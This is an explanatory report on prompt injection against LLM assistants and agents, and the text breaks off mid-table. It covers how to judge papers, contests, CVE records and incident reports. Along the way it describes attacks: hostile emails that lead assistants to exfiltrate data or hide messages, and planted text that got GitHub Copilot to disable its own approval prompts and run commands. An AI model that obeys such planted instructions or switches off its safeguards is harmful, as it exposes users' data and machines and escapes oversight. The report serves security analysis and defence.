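# Evidence on prompt injection: how to read and combine research papers, vulnerability disclosures and incident reports

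## What prompt injection is and what would count as evidence about it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker supplies text that the model should handle as data, such as an email to summarise, and the model follows it as an instruction. The attack was named in September 2022 and matters more now because companies have since connected language models to mailboxes, browsers and office files. Academics, software companies, security firms, vulnerability databases and journalists all publish evidence about it, often using the same words to address different questions.

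### How a model comes to obey the wrong text

Suppose a developer has instructed an email assistant to help users with their mailbox, search messages when necessary and send replies on request. A user asks for a summary of their unread mail. The software fetches the unread messages, including one from a stranger that contains an instruction to find the latest invoice and forward it to an outside address. The software then joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the messages into one long sequence. The model processes this sequence as tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts which token comes next. If the most likely continuation is a command to the mail tool to forward the invoice to the outside address, the invoice is sent.

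Developers can prevent this kind of mix-up in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a username. Developers block the attack by sending their own command to the database separately from the user's input, so that the database can never run the input as a command. Language models have no such separation. Inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", wrote David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges, and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem.

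Developers mark each stretch of text that current models receive to show whether it came from the developer, the user or an outside tool, and they train the models to rank the first two above the third. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how a model represents these labels internally. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, using identical text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then relabelled an entire ordinary conversation about gardening as user text. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning, at 85% on average, and as user text at only 2%, so style had more influence than the label. The same measure predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (an AI system that acts through tools)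 leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Whether a message is an attack also depends on context that its wording doesn't supply. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email asking for "the IPO details", which may be a normal request from a colleague but may be an injection from anyone else. Similarly, a line in a document about sending a report to some address is content if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. A suspicious sentence is therefore weak evidence of an attack unless its sender, its reader and the task are also known.

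### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the company Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022 under the name "command injection". The public learned of it that September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted a prompt asking GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the directions above it and output a taunt instead, and GPT-3 did so. A day later the independent researcher Simon Willison proposed the present name, by analogy with SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Within the week a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered any post about remote work, and strangers immediately took it over, getting it to threaten in one reply to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

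Those were direct injections, in which the attacker types to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) examined indirect injections, in which the attacker plants text in content that the model later reads for someone else, so the user becomes the victim. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which followed instructions in invisible text on a web page open in the user's browser, and on applications they had built themselves. The paper already listed email assistants among the likely targets. The hostile message in the mailbox is an indirect injection, and most current concern is about this kind.

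Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, though people often use the same name for both. It means getting a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained about this confusion and offered the test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, that it isn't prompt injection if nobody has joined trusted text to untrusted text. A person who gets forbidden instructions out of a bare chatbot has jailbroken it. The email about the invoice is not a jailbreak, because forwarding invoices is an ordinary job for an email assistant. A single message can do both, as when planted text first has to get the model past a refusal.

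Some sources do not separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. Pillar Security points out in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* that two of the field's standard references, the OWASP list of risks for language-model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. Counts based on their labels may therefore include people jailbreaking their own chatbots. Sources also disagree about when an injection has happened. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) treat the step as complete once the hostile text has entered the model's input. Under the definition used here, the model must also obey that text. An email that the assistant read but ignored is therefore a failed attempt in this report, although Brodt and colleagues would count it as a successful first stage.

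### Four claims that people run together

Someone who writes that prompt injection is a real threat to email assistants may mean that the attack is possible, that it works on a product people use, that attackers attempt it, or that it has caused harm. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

It is easiest to establish that an attack is possible. A researcher can build an assistant, send it hostile email and record what it does. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a public contest that did this with a simulated assistant and an invented mailbox. An entry succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences failed to flag it, and the model called the mail tool with exactly the right address and content. The 839 participants produced 208,095 distinct attack texts. About 29,000 of those triggered the tool, and about 3,000 did so without a defence catching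 them.

That is enough to show that an email can hijack an assistant. But the contestants knew which defences were in place, received feedback on every try, had no penalty for failing and were competing for prize money, and the mailbox belonged to no real person. Whether the same emails would hijack a commercial assistant depends on its model, filters and permissions.

To support a claim about a product, researchers have to attack the product itself. A demonstration is an attack on a real product that harms no outside users. The best-known one is EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an outsider's email led Copilot to retrieve data that wasn't in the email and encode it in a request that the outsider could observe.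 The recipient didn't have to click on anything. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack got past Microsoft's injection filter and its removal of suspicious links, then sent the data out through a Microsoft Teams address that Copilot's security policy allowed. A simulated mailbox couldn't have tested that last step, because it depended on Microsoft's own list of permitted addresses.

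Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known exploitation against customers. The flaw has a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The copy at GCVE (2025) lists "Exploitation: none" and "Technical Impact: total", a judgement that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded on 14 June 2025, three days after the record appeared. The two values are compatible because a flaw can expose everything without having any known victims.

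Vendors, the companies that make or run these products, also demonstrate attacks on their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) contains two stories about email attacks on the company's browser agent that a hurried reader could mistake for real incidents. The first is a hypothetical example in which a hostile message gets the agent to forward the user's tax documents. The second comes from a test in which the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI's own automated attacker had found the exploit and planted the email that triggered it.

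Evidence of attempts consists of injection text that someone other than a tester put where an AI system might read it, whether or not any AI system did anything in response. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on phishing emails containing such text, which the security firm Barracuda described in October 2026. The sample looked like internal correspondence. It carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions that could make an assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent in its summary. The emails are evidence that someone attempted prompt injection, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino names no assistant that followed the instructions.

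Harm is the hardest of the four to prove. This report calls it a production incident, meaning a case in which a hostile party's injection changed what a deployed system did to real users or data. For the email assistant, an investigator would want a record that the assistant read the hostile message, a record of what it did next, and some reason to think it would not have done so otherwise. Barracuda's emails show why the last of these is hard to establish. If a recipient opened the attachment and lost a password, the lure aimed at humans could have caused that without any AI summary, and the theft would then be ordinary phishing. To attribute the theft to the injection, the investigator would need the summary the assistant wrote and some sign that the victim acted on it.

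The victim may also lack access to the records that would show an attack. In the ShadowLeak demonstration, researchers used a crafted email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, connected to a Gmail account, search the inbox for sensitive data and send it to an outside address. The request left from the service's own servers, so, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes, the theft could be missing from the user's browser and from the employer's monitoring. An employer that found nothing in its own logs would have learned little. The strength of a claim of "no known exploitation" therefore depends on the records behind it, and to a large extent on whether the vendor searched them.

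A proven production incident also proves the other three claims, since the attack must have been possible, it must have worked on the product, and an attacker must have tried it. The other three claims don't prove that an incident happened. Attackers may send injections that no current assistant obeys, and a serious attack shown in a demonstration may never be used by an attacker, perhaps because the vendor fixed the flaw before anyone else heard of it. The Twitter bot of 2022 was unusual because it posted its replies in public, so anyone could see both the attempts and their success, whereas email assistants work in private.

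Writers often confuse these claims, usually by using a word loosely. Rijo calls EchoLeak the "first industrial-scale casualty" of prompt injection, although Microsoft knew of no affected customer. *EchoLeak* has "real-world" in its subtitle because researchers had attacked a real product, but according to its own timeline there was no exploitation in the wild. Brodt and colleagues analyse 36 "prominent studies and real-world incidents" as one list, which is reasonable for showing how attacks have grown more elaborate. Anyone who quotes the 36 as a count of incidents changes the claim, because the list also includes studies.

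### From sources to an answerable question

Most of the evidence comes from five kinds of source. Research papers report attacks under conditions the researchers control, and are mainly evidence of what is possible. Vulnerability records and security advisories document flaws in named products. Vendors and security firms, which usually have something to sell, publish their own tests, often on systems outsiders cannot examine. Scans of the web and email traffic count attempts. Incident reports describe what happened to deployed products and their users. They are the natural place to look for harm, though many do not document any.

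The work goes best in a fixed order. The first step is to choose the question, because it determines which of these sources can help. The second is to read each source for what its method could have detected. The third is to trace each claim back to its origin. EchoLeak, for instance, appears in a vulnerability record, a case study and the trade press, and Abdelnabi and colleagues cite it as a reason for choosing email for their contest, but it is one flaw in one product. The fourth step is coding, which means describing every case in the same terms (who attacked, what system, what happened) so that a contest entry isn't grouped with a theft. It makes sense to combine the cases and attach a level of confidence to the result only after these steps.

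An answerable question about prompt injection names a system, an attacker, a period and an outcome. For example, between January and June 2026, did anyone other than a tester use an email from outside a company to make Microsoft 365 Copilot send that company's data to an outsider? "How big is the threat?" is too broad for evidence to settle. A contest with 208,095 attack texts and a vulnerability with no known victims are both relevant to it, but no amount of either kind of evidence will answer it.

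The contest doesn't answer this question, because it involved a different system. EchoLeak doesn't answer it either, because it belongs to 2025 and its attackers were researchers, though it remains a good reason to ask. A customer's investigation, a statement from Microsoft about what it searched for in its logs, or stolen data with a traceable route would count as evidence. Changing one term of the question changes what counts. If the outcome is that Copilot *could* leak the data, a demonstration on the version in service during those months is enough. If the attacker is an employee, the email comes from inside the company, where the assistant may treat the sender as trusted, so tests that used only outside senders no longer answer the question.

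## Reading research papers: what an attack success rate does and does not show

Most research papers on prompt injection report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal. To measure it, researchers give a model a user's task and a planted text, then count the attempts that meet their criterion for success.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that repeated this experiment many thousands of times. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox holds a fake marketing email, and the attacker writes part of its text. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline. The organisers insert the attacker's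 text into a prepared conversation and let the model continue. A program checks whether the model made the tool call that marks the email as read, and a second language model scores whether the reply conceals this. An attempt counts as a success only if it passes both checks.

The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. But participants could read the model's reply before asking for a verdict, and they asked for only 67,634 verdicts. Dividing by verdicts instead of attempts would give a success rate of 12.8%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the report on an earlier and larger competition, contains a similar gap. It reports about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes, or 3.4%, but its results table gives an overall rate of 12.7%. The table must use a different denominator or a different way of averaging.

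An attack success rate depends on what counts as success as much as on the denominator. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition in which an attack succeeded only if the model carried out a harmful action and concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Without the concealment requirement, the reported rate would have been nearly twice as high for the same behaviour.

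### One attempt, a hundred attempts and no successes

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. One paper could report a success rate of 1% for this system and another 63%, and both would be right, because the first reports the share of attempts that succeed and the second reports the share of goals that the attacker reaches within 100 attempts.

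Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this mismatch in a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods. The reported rates were 89% and 31%, but the first method had 392 tries at each goal and the second had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The same arithmetic applies to prompt injection.

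The arithmetic assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. Real attempts rarely meet this assumption. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. An automated attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

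The most likely reason is that some goals are much harder than others. If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding on half of the goals and no chance on the other half, the average success rate is still 1% per attempt. But after 100 attempts, the attacker would have reached about 43% of the goals, instead of the 63% expected if every goal had a 1% success rate.

Attackers who learn push the result the other way. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that tried to extract three secrets from a model's hidden instructions. It made ten attempts per round and revised them between rounds. One defence, which placed security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt, had a leak rate of 0.4% over 25 rounds, and the worst leak was a fragment of the instructions. In a longer run, the defence held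 until round 277, when the attacker obtained all the secrets at once. Nobody could have predicted that from the early rate, so measured results at one, ten and a hundred attempts are more informative than an extrapolation from one.

By the usual 95% standard, zero successes in 100 independent trials rules out only true success rates above about 3%. At a rate of 3%, the chance of 100 failed attacks in a row is 0.97^100, or about 5%. The general formula is called the rule of three, and it puts the upper limit after zero successes in *n* independent trials at about 3 divided by *n*. A limit of 3% isn't very reassuring, because at that rate the chance that at least one of the next 100 independent attempts would succeed is about 95%.

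Samples of this size are common. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) reports 90 trials per condition for its main defences and 45 for another. It recommends, in its limitations section, treating the smaller sample as directional only.

The rule of three accounts only for chance, and only for attacks like the ones tested. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), none of 949 planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.5, which had no added defence. By the rule of three, the true attack success rate would be below about 0.3%. The researchers warn against that reading because the benchmark may lack attacks that work on this model.

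### Fixed lists flatter defences

A benchmark is a standard set of tests that many researchers reuse. Many of these results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent with tools for jobs such as banking and travel booking. It comes with attack texts that its makers wrote in 2024, and anyone who designs a defence can see them. A filter may learn to recognise their wording without getting better at recognising other attacks, and a newer model may resist these texts because its developers trained it against similar ones.

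Chang and colleagues showed how quickly a list of attack cases can become outdated. The old cases they selected never succeeded against a recent model, with or without a defence. New cases they generated succeeded 17.5% of the time against the undefended model and slightly more often, 20% of the time, when it used a defence called MELON. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of 40 cases. In a set of that size, the difference between 17.5% and 20% is one case.

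An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. The best-known evidence on how much this matters is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They attacked 12 published defences, two of them aimed mainly at jailbreaking, using whichever of their methods seemed most likely to work against each. These methods included several kinds of automated search and an online contest with more than 500 people. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with the new ones. PIGuard was more resistant than the other filters,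 but attacks on it still succeeded 71% of the time.

On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human attackers 100%. For the human figure, a scenario counts as broken if anyone in the crowd broke it, so the figure doesn't measure how often a typical person succeeds. It does show that people still find attacks that automated search misses.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They also followed each defence's own test procedure where they could, and they warn that the numbers may not be comparable across defences. The study is therefore strong evidence against the near-zero rates in the original papers, but much weaker evidence of how often an attacker with less skill, time or information would succeed.

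Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested a weaker attacker of this kind. Their automated attacker had a small budget and was told only whether each text had worked, not which defence was in place. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. That is far below the 71% in Nasr and colleagues' experiment, but their attacker could also see the detectors' confidence scores, and the two experiments differ in other ways. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. Averaged across defences, the success rate on one small open model was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another model, the adaptive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher than the fixed rate.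 A fixed list can therefore understate the risk by a little or a lot, depending on the defence and on how much effort the attacker makes.

### Defences that held

Some defences have survived adaptive attacks. Progent checks each of an agent's proposed tool calls against a set of permissions, without trying to recognise hostile text. Of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested, five kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini, but only Progent also did so against adaptive attacks.

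Narisetty and colleagues at the company LaunchSafe also tested Progent. On a small open model, it cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their own adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. They describe this as one small-scale result from a single handwritten attack template. The adaptive attack may have been weak, since it did worse than the fixed attacks it should improve on. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents another defence that judges tool calls, and adaptive attacks against it succeeded 6.56% and 9.84% of the time on two models. The researchers allowed 200 tries per case and found no increase when they allowed 500. This test was more demanding, but the people who built the defence also ran the attack.

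A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate by stopping the agent from doing its job. CaMeL works out what the agent may do from the user's request alone, so that text the agent reads later can't change the plan. Narisetty and colleagues cite its developers' finding that the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, against 84% without the defence, and that no injections of the kind CaMeL was meant to stop succeeded. In tests by Chang and colleagues, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate of any defence, 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. Two other defences look equally good by attack success rate, at 7.5% each, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks with one and 40% with the other.

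A defence's name doesn't guarantee its performance either, because researchers often rebuild or reconfigure defences. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on, but with them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. *INFUSE* (2026) tested simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent on 200 cases per model and found no clear benefit. In nine of ten comparisons, the margin of error overlapped with the undefended result. The researchers limit that conclusion to their simplified versions.

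### Competitions and the data they leave behind

A competition tests models against many people with different ideas, which an automated test can't do, but its results still need careful reading. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues report, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the 13 models, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. Participants still attacked it successfully at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, or 35.1%. When the organisers later reran 2,679 successful attacks from across the competition, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 0.5% and 35.1% figures are both accurate, so people can quote whichever supports their view of the model without misreporting the competition.

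Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks that must succeed in a single turn, because participants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger. Most outsiders wouldn't have that information. But the rates are averages over hundreds of people of mixed skill, and a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. An expert's rate could be well above the average, so the figures are an upper bound only for attackers who are no more skilled than the participants and have less information.

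Multiplying 0.5% by the number of emails an assistant reads doesn't estimate how many attacks would succeed either. The rate applies to hostile emails written for that scenario, and most emails in a mailbox aren't attacks. An estimate would also require knowing how many attacks people send and how good those attacks are, which competitions don't measure.

After a contest, researchers reuse the winning attacks as test data, so these attacks also become a fixed list. *CounterSteer* (2026) examined entries to LLMail-Inject, the contest with the simulated mailbox. When a team had sent the same email to both of the contest's models under the same defence, an email that beat one model also beat the other in 44 of 307 cases (14.3%). The share ranged from 4.5% to 38.9% depending on the defence. If old winning attacks fail on a new model, that is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

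An entry in a dataset of successful attacks shows that an attack worked once, but the same attack may fail when rerun on the same model. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on their original targets and found that many didn't work reliably, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

### What gets published, and how authors count

Researchers often have nothing to publish when an attack fails, but they have every reason to publish the tests a defence passed. Readers will therefore tend to overestimate how easily systems break if they read only attack papers, and to underestimate it if they read only defence papers. The size of either bias is hard to know because there is no record of the missing experiments.

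*RAISED* (2026) is a rare example of a paper that doesn't treat failed attacks as proof of a strong defence. The researchers trained models to resist injections and ran an existing adaptive attack tool against them. In most configurations the tool never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from and couldn't improve. The researchers didn't count those results, since a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

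Authors also choose what counts as success. *AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) counts a prompt as successful if it gets past a filter, whether or not any model then obeys it. The paper's most striking figure is 97.6%, for prompts that combine disguised text with emotional pressure, but Wang calculated this figure without testing the combination. The two techniques scored 76% and 44% separately, which would give a combined rate of about 87% if they worked independently. Wang then added 11 percentage points for how well the two complement each other.

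Simple success tests can also give wrong results. AgentDojo scores some cases by checking for particular words in the agent's answer. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, an agent that harmlessly quotes a hotel review word for word can therefore be counted as hijacked. Errors like this matter most when the true success rate is low. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the test identifies all of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the failed attacks. The reported rate will be about 3%, and two thirds of the reported successes will be errors. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that two equally safe models will appear to differ if the test makes more of these errors with one than with the other.

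Deep and colleagues' success test has the opposite problem, because it can miss leaks. They report zero leaks in 15,000 attacks for a defence that blocks any reply containing the hidden text, but their test checks for the same exact text. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or encoded it, the filter would have let it through and the test would have recorded no leak. They acknowledge this near the end of the paper. The abstract reports the zero and then recommends verifying defences with "tools like Swept AI", the product of the company where most of the authors work.

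A commercial interest is a reason to look harder at the choices that favoured the product, but it doesn't make the result wrong. The same paper has useful data on how short tests make defences look stronger than they are. Dziemian and colleagues also include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models the competition tested, alongside staff of government institutes. Results are even harder to judge when a company publishes tests of its own system without a paper that others can check.

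Attack success rates can also be out of date by the time they are published, because developers replace models faster than researchers can publish. Google released Gemini 3 Pro while Dziemian and colleagues were preparing their paper, and they included it when they reran the successful attacks. These worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The competition's 8.5% was already out of date as a figure for Google's current model.

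### Peer review, preprints and versions

Peer reviewers judge whether a study's method is sound, whether the work is new, and whether the conclusions follow from the results. They rarely rerun experiments, and they can't test a model that its developer has withdrawn.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, on subjects including prompt injection, bug-finding and code repair. Every paper had at least one of nine common flaws, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the flaws found. The most common flaw, found in 73.6% of papers, was failing to identify the exact model. To test whether this mattered, the team ran the same set of attacks on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The attacks extracted a secret from one version in 4.63% of attempts and from the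 other in 16.11%, so a paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either rate.

Peer review also doesn't widen what a study measures. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a reviewed study of filters in *IEEE Access*, used a fixed set of attacks and states that success means getting past the filter, not causing harm. Its most useful result is that a filter scoring above 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy still blocked about a third of a set of harmless texts on security-related subjects. The texts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would probably see fewer false alarms. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found that the best filter changed with the test conditions, and *PIArena* (2026) reports that defences which do well on one benchmark often fail on others.

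Much of the literature reaches readers as preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review. The exact share is hard to give because a preprint may later pass review under the same title. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), dated six months after the work of Nasr and colleagues, still listed that work's submission as pending, although it had already influenced the field. Preprints are too useful to ignore in a field that moves this fast, but readers have to do some of the checking that reviewers would have done. They can't leave it to review articles, which may misreport results. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), for example, gives the adaptive success rate against PIGuard as 89%, while the original paper reports 71%.

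Authors can also change a preprint after people have begun to cite it. Narisetty and colleagues originally argued that nobody had properly tested defences like Progent against adaptive attackers. In a later version they added their own experiment, and they now report in the abstract that the defence held, but an older passage still describes the question as untested. Two people could therefore cite this paper for opposite claims, so a citation to a preprint should include the version or its date.

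### Questions to ask of a reported rate

Readers can find most of these problems by asking a few questions. The table gives the answers for the 0.5% attack success rate that Dziemian and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Question | Answer for the 0.5% |
|---|---|
| Which model, and with which settings? | Claude Opus 4.5, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off |
| What was the system doing? | 37 prepared scenarios involving office-style tools, coding or operating a computer |
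| What counted as success? | In most scenarios, a harmful action and a reply that concealed it |
| What is the denominator? | About 12,000 distinct attempts, including those that nobody submitted for a verdict |
| How many tries did each goal get? | About 320 on average, though participants chose where to spend them |
| Who attacked, and could they adapt? | Members of the public competing for prizes, who saw the model's replies and could try again |
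| What did the attackers know? | The conversation so far and the exact action to trigger, but not the name of the model |
| Could the system still do useful work? | The rate gives no information about this |
| Who ran the test? | The company Gray Swan AI, with co-authors at Anthropic and other developers |
| Can outsiders repeat it? | Partly: the test software is public, but most of the attack texts are not |

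If a paper leaves the model, the success test or the denominator unclear, it may still show that an attack is possible, but its success rate shouldn't be compared with those from other papers.

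## Reading vulnerability records and security advisories

Research papers mostly test models in prepared scenarios. Vulnerability records and advisories concern named products, so they are better evidence that an attack works on something people use. An advisory is a notice from a vendor or software project that describes a flaw and what users should do about it. A CVE record gives the flaw a shared reference number. Both exist to help people fix software, so they are a poor basis for counting prompt injections.

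### From a private report to a public record

On 29 June 2025 a security blogger privately told Microsoft that an attacker could use planted text to take over a developer's computer through GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and edits code. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the blogger's later account, reports that Microsoft reproduced the attack, asked some questions and replied a few weeks later that it was already tracking the problem. A second researcher had also reported the flaw, and a third seems to have found it in parallel. Microsoft fixed it in its August security updates and published the vulnerability record, CVE-2025-53773, on 12 August.

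Microsoft could publish the record itself because it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), one of the organisations that may issue CVE numbers. The current rules, in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. Under these rules, the CNA whose remit best fits the flaw decides first whether it counts as a vulnerability. That CNA is often the company that made the product, and it also writes the description and chooses the weakness label and severity score.

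The finder can contest a refusal. If the flaw is already public and the company declines to issue a number, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to issue the number. If the flaw is still private and the company denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that acts as a CNA of last resort, also accepts requests from finders when the supplier is unwilling or unreachable. Contesting a refusal takes work, and nobody tracks how many finders give up.

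After a record is published, other organisations add their own judgements. The US agency CISA notes whether it knows of any exploitation. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards institute NIST, copies the record and may add a list of affected products or a second severity score. One page can therefore combine judgements that three organisations made on different days.

The rules also affect how many records a problem produces. The Copilot flaw has one number, although three people found it. Products that share the same faulty code share a number, while flaws that developers can fix independently get separate ones. When several products are vulnerable because of how another product works, each gets its own number if there is a safe way to use that other product, and they all share one if there isn't. In practice CNAs issue a number for each affected agent, although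 someone who agrees with David C that developers may never fully fix prompt injection could argue that the whole problem deserves only one. The record count therefore partly reflects how many companies and projects have built agents.

### One flaw in two accounts

The attack on Copilot relied on agent mode, in which, according to Embrace The Red, Copilot could create and change files in a project without asking the user. One of those files holds settings for the code editor VS Code, and a single line in it turns off all requests for the user's approval. The planted text, which could be in a source file, a web page or a bug report, told Copilot to add that line and then run a command. In the demonstration, the command opened the computer's calculator, a common and harmless way to show that an attacker could run anything. The author then made Copilot download malware and connect the machine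 to a remote control server.

The official record, the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), describes a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker run code locally. The phrase "prompt injection" appears only in the URL of a link to the finder's post, and the CVE Program, not Microsoft, added that link.

| Field | Value | Who set it | What the finder's account adds |
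|---|---|---|---|
| Affected product | Visual Studio 2022, from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12 | Microsoft | The demonstration used VS Code, a different program |
| Weakness label | CWE-77, command injection | Microsoft | The command came from a model that obeyed planted text |
| Severity | 7.8 out of 10 | Microsoft | The attacker could take full control of the machine |
| Attack vector | Local | Microsoft | The planted text could arrive from the web |
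| Exploit code | Unproven | Microsoft | A working attack, with videos |
| Exploitation | None | CISA | No report of real victims |
| Technical impact | Total | CISA | The same conclusion |

In CVSS, the scoring system behind these ratings, an attack counts as "local" if the attacker is at the keyboard, but also if the attacker has to get a user to open something on the user's own machine, such as a malicious document.

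"Unproven" is harder to defend, since it means that no exploit code is available or that the exploit is only theoretical. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, a page that spells out Microsoft's ratings, also lists the flaw as "Not Exploited" and future exploitation as "Less Likely". But the NVD tags the link to the finder's post as "Exploit" in data reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773*. Microsoft may have chosen its rating before the post appeared, but it kept the rating when it updated its part of the record in February 2026. A rating of "proof of concept" would raise the adjusted score, which accounts for exploit code and available fixes, only from 6.8 to 7.0. The rating could matter more in a threat assessment, because an analyst who filters out unproven exploits would discard a flaw with a public demonstration.

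CISA's "none" has a similar weakness. CISA dated its judgement to the afternoon of 13 August, when the record already linked to the working attack. On other records, CISA enters "poc" (proof of concept) when someone has published an exploit.

Microsoft's record for CVE-2025-53773 is adequate for its intended readers, administrators who need to know what to update. Microsoft's term, "command injection", describes the part it could repair. The company could stop an agent from switching off its own safeguards without making the model any better at distinguishing data from instructions. The Stack reports that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, described its Copilot Chat extension for VS Code as vulnerable to prompt injection through external data, with code execution among the possible results. A search of CVE descriptions for "prompt injection" would still miss CVE-2025-53773.

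### Counting by label

Searching by weakness label looks more systematic. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. Its label for prompt injection is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, which was added in version 4.16 from a submission made in June 2024. In early December 2026, a public database at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, listed 32 records on its page for that label. The ten with the highest numbers are listed below.

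| Record and product | What the record describes | Prompt injection? | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
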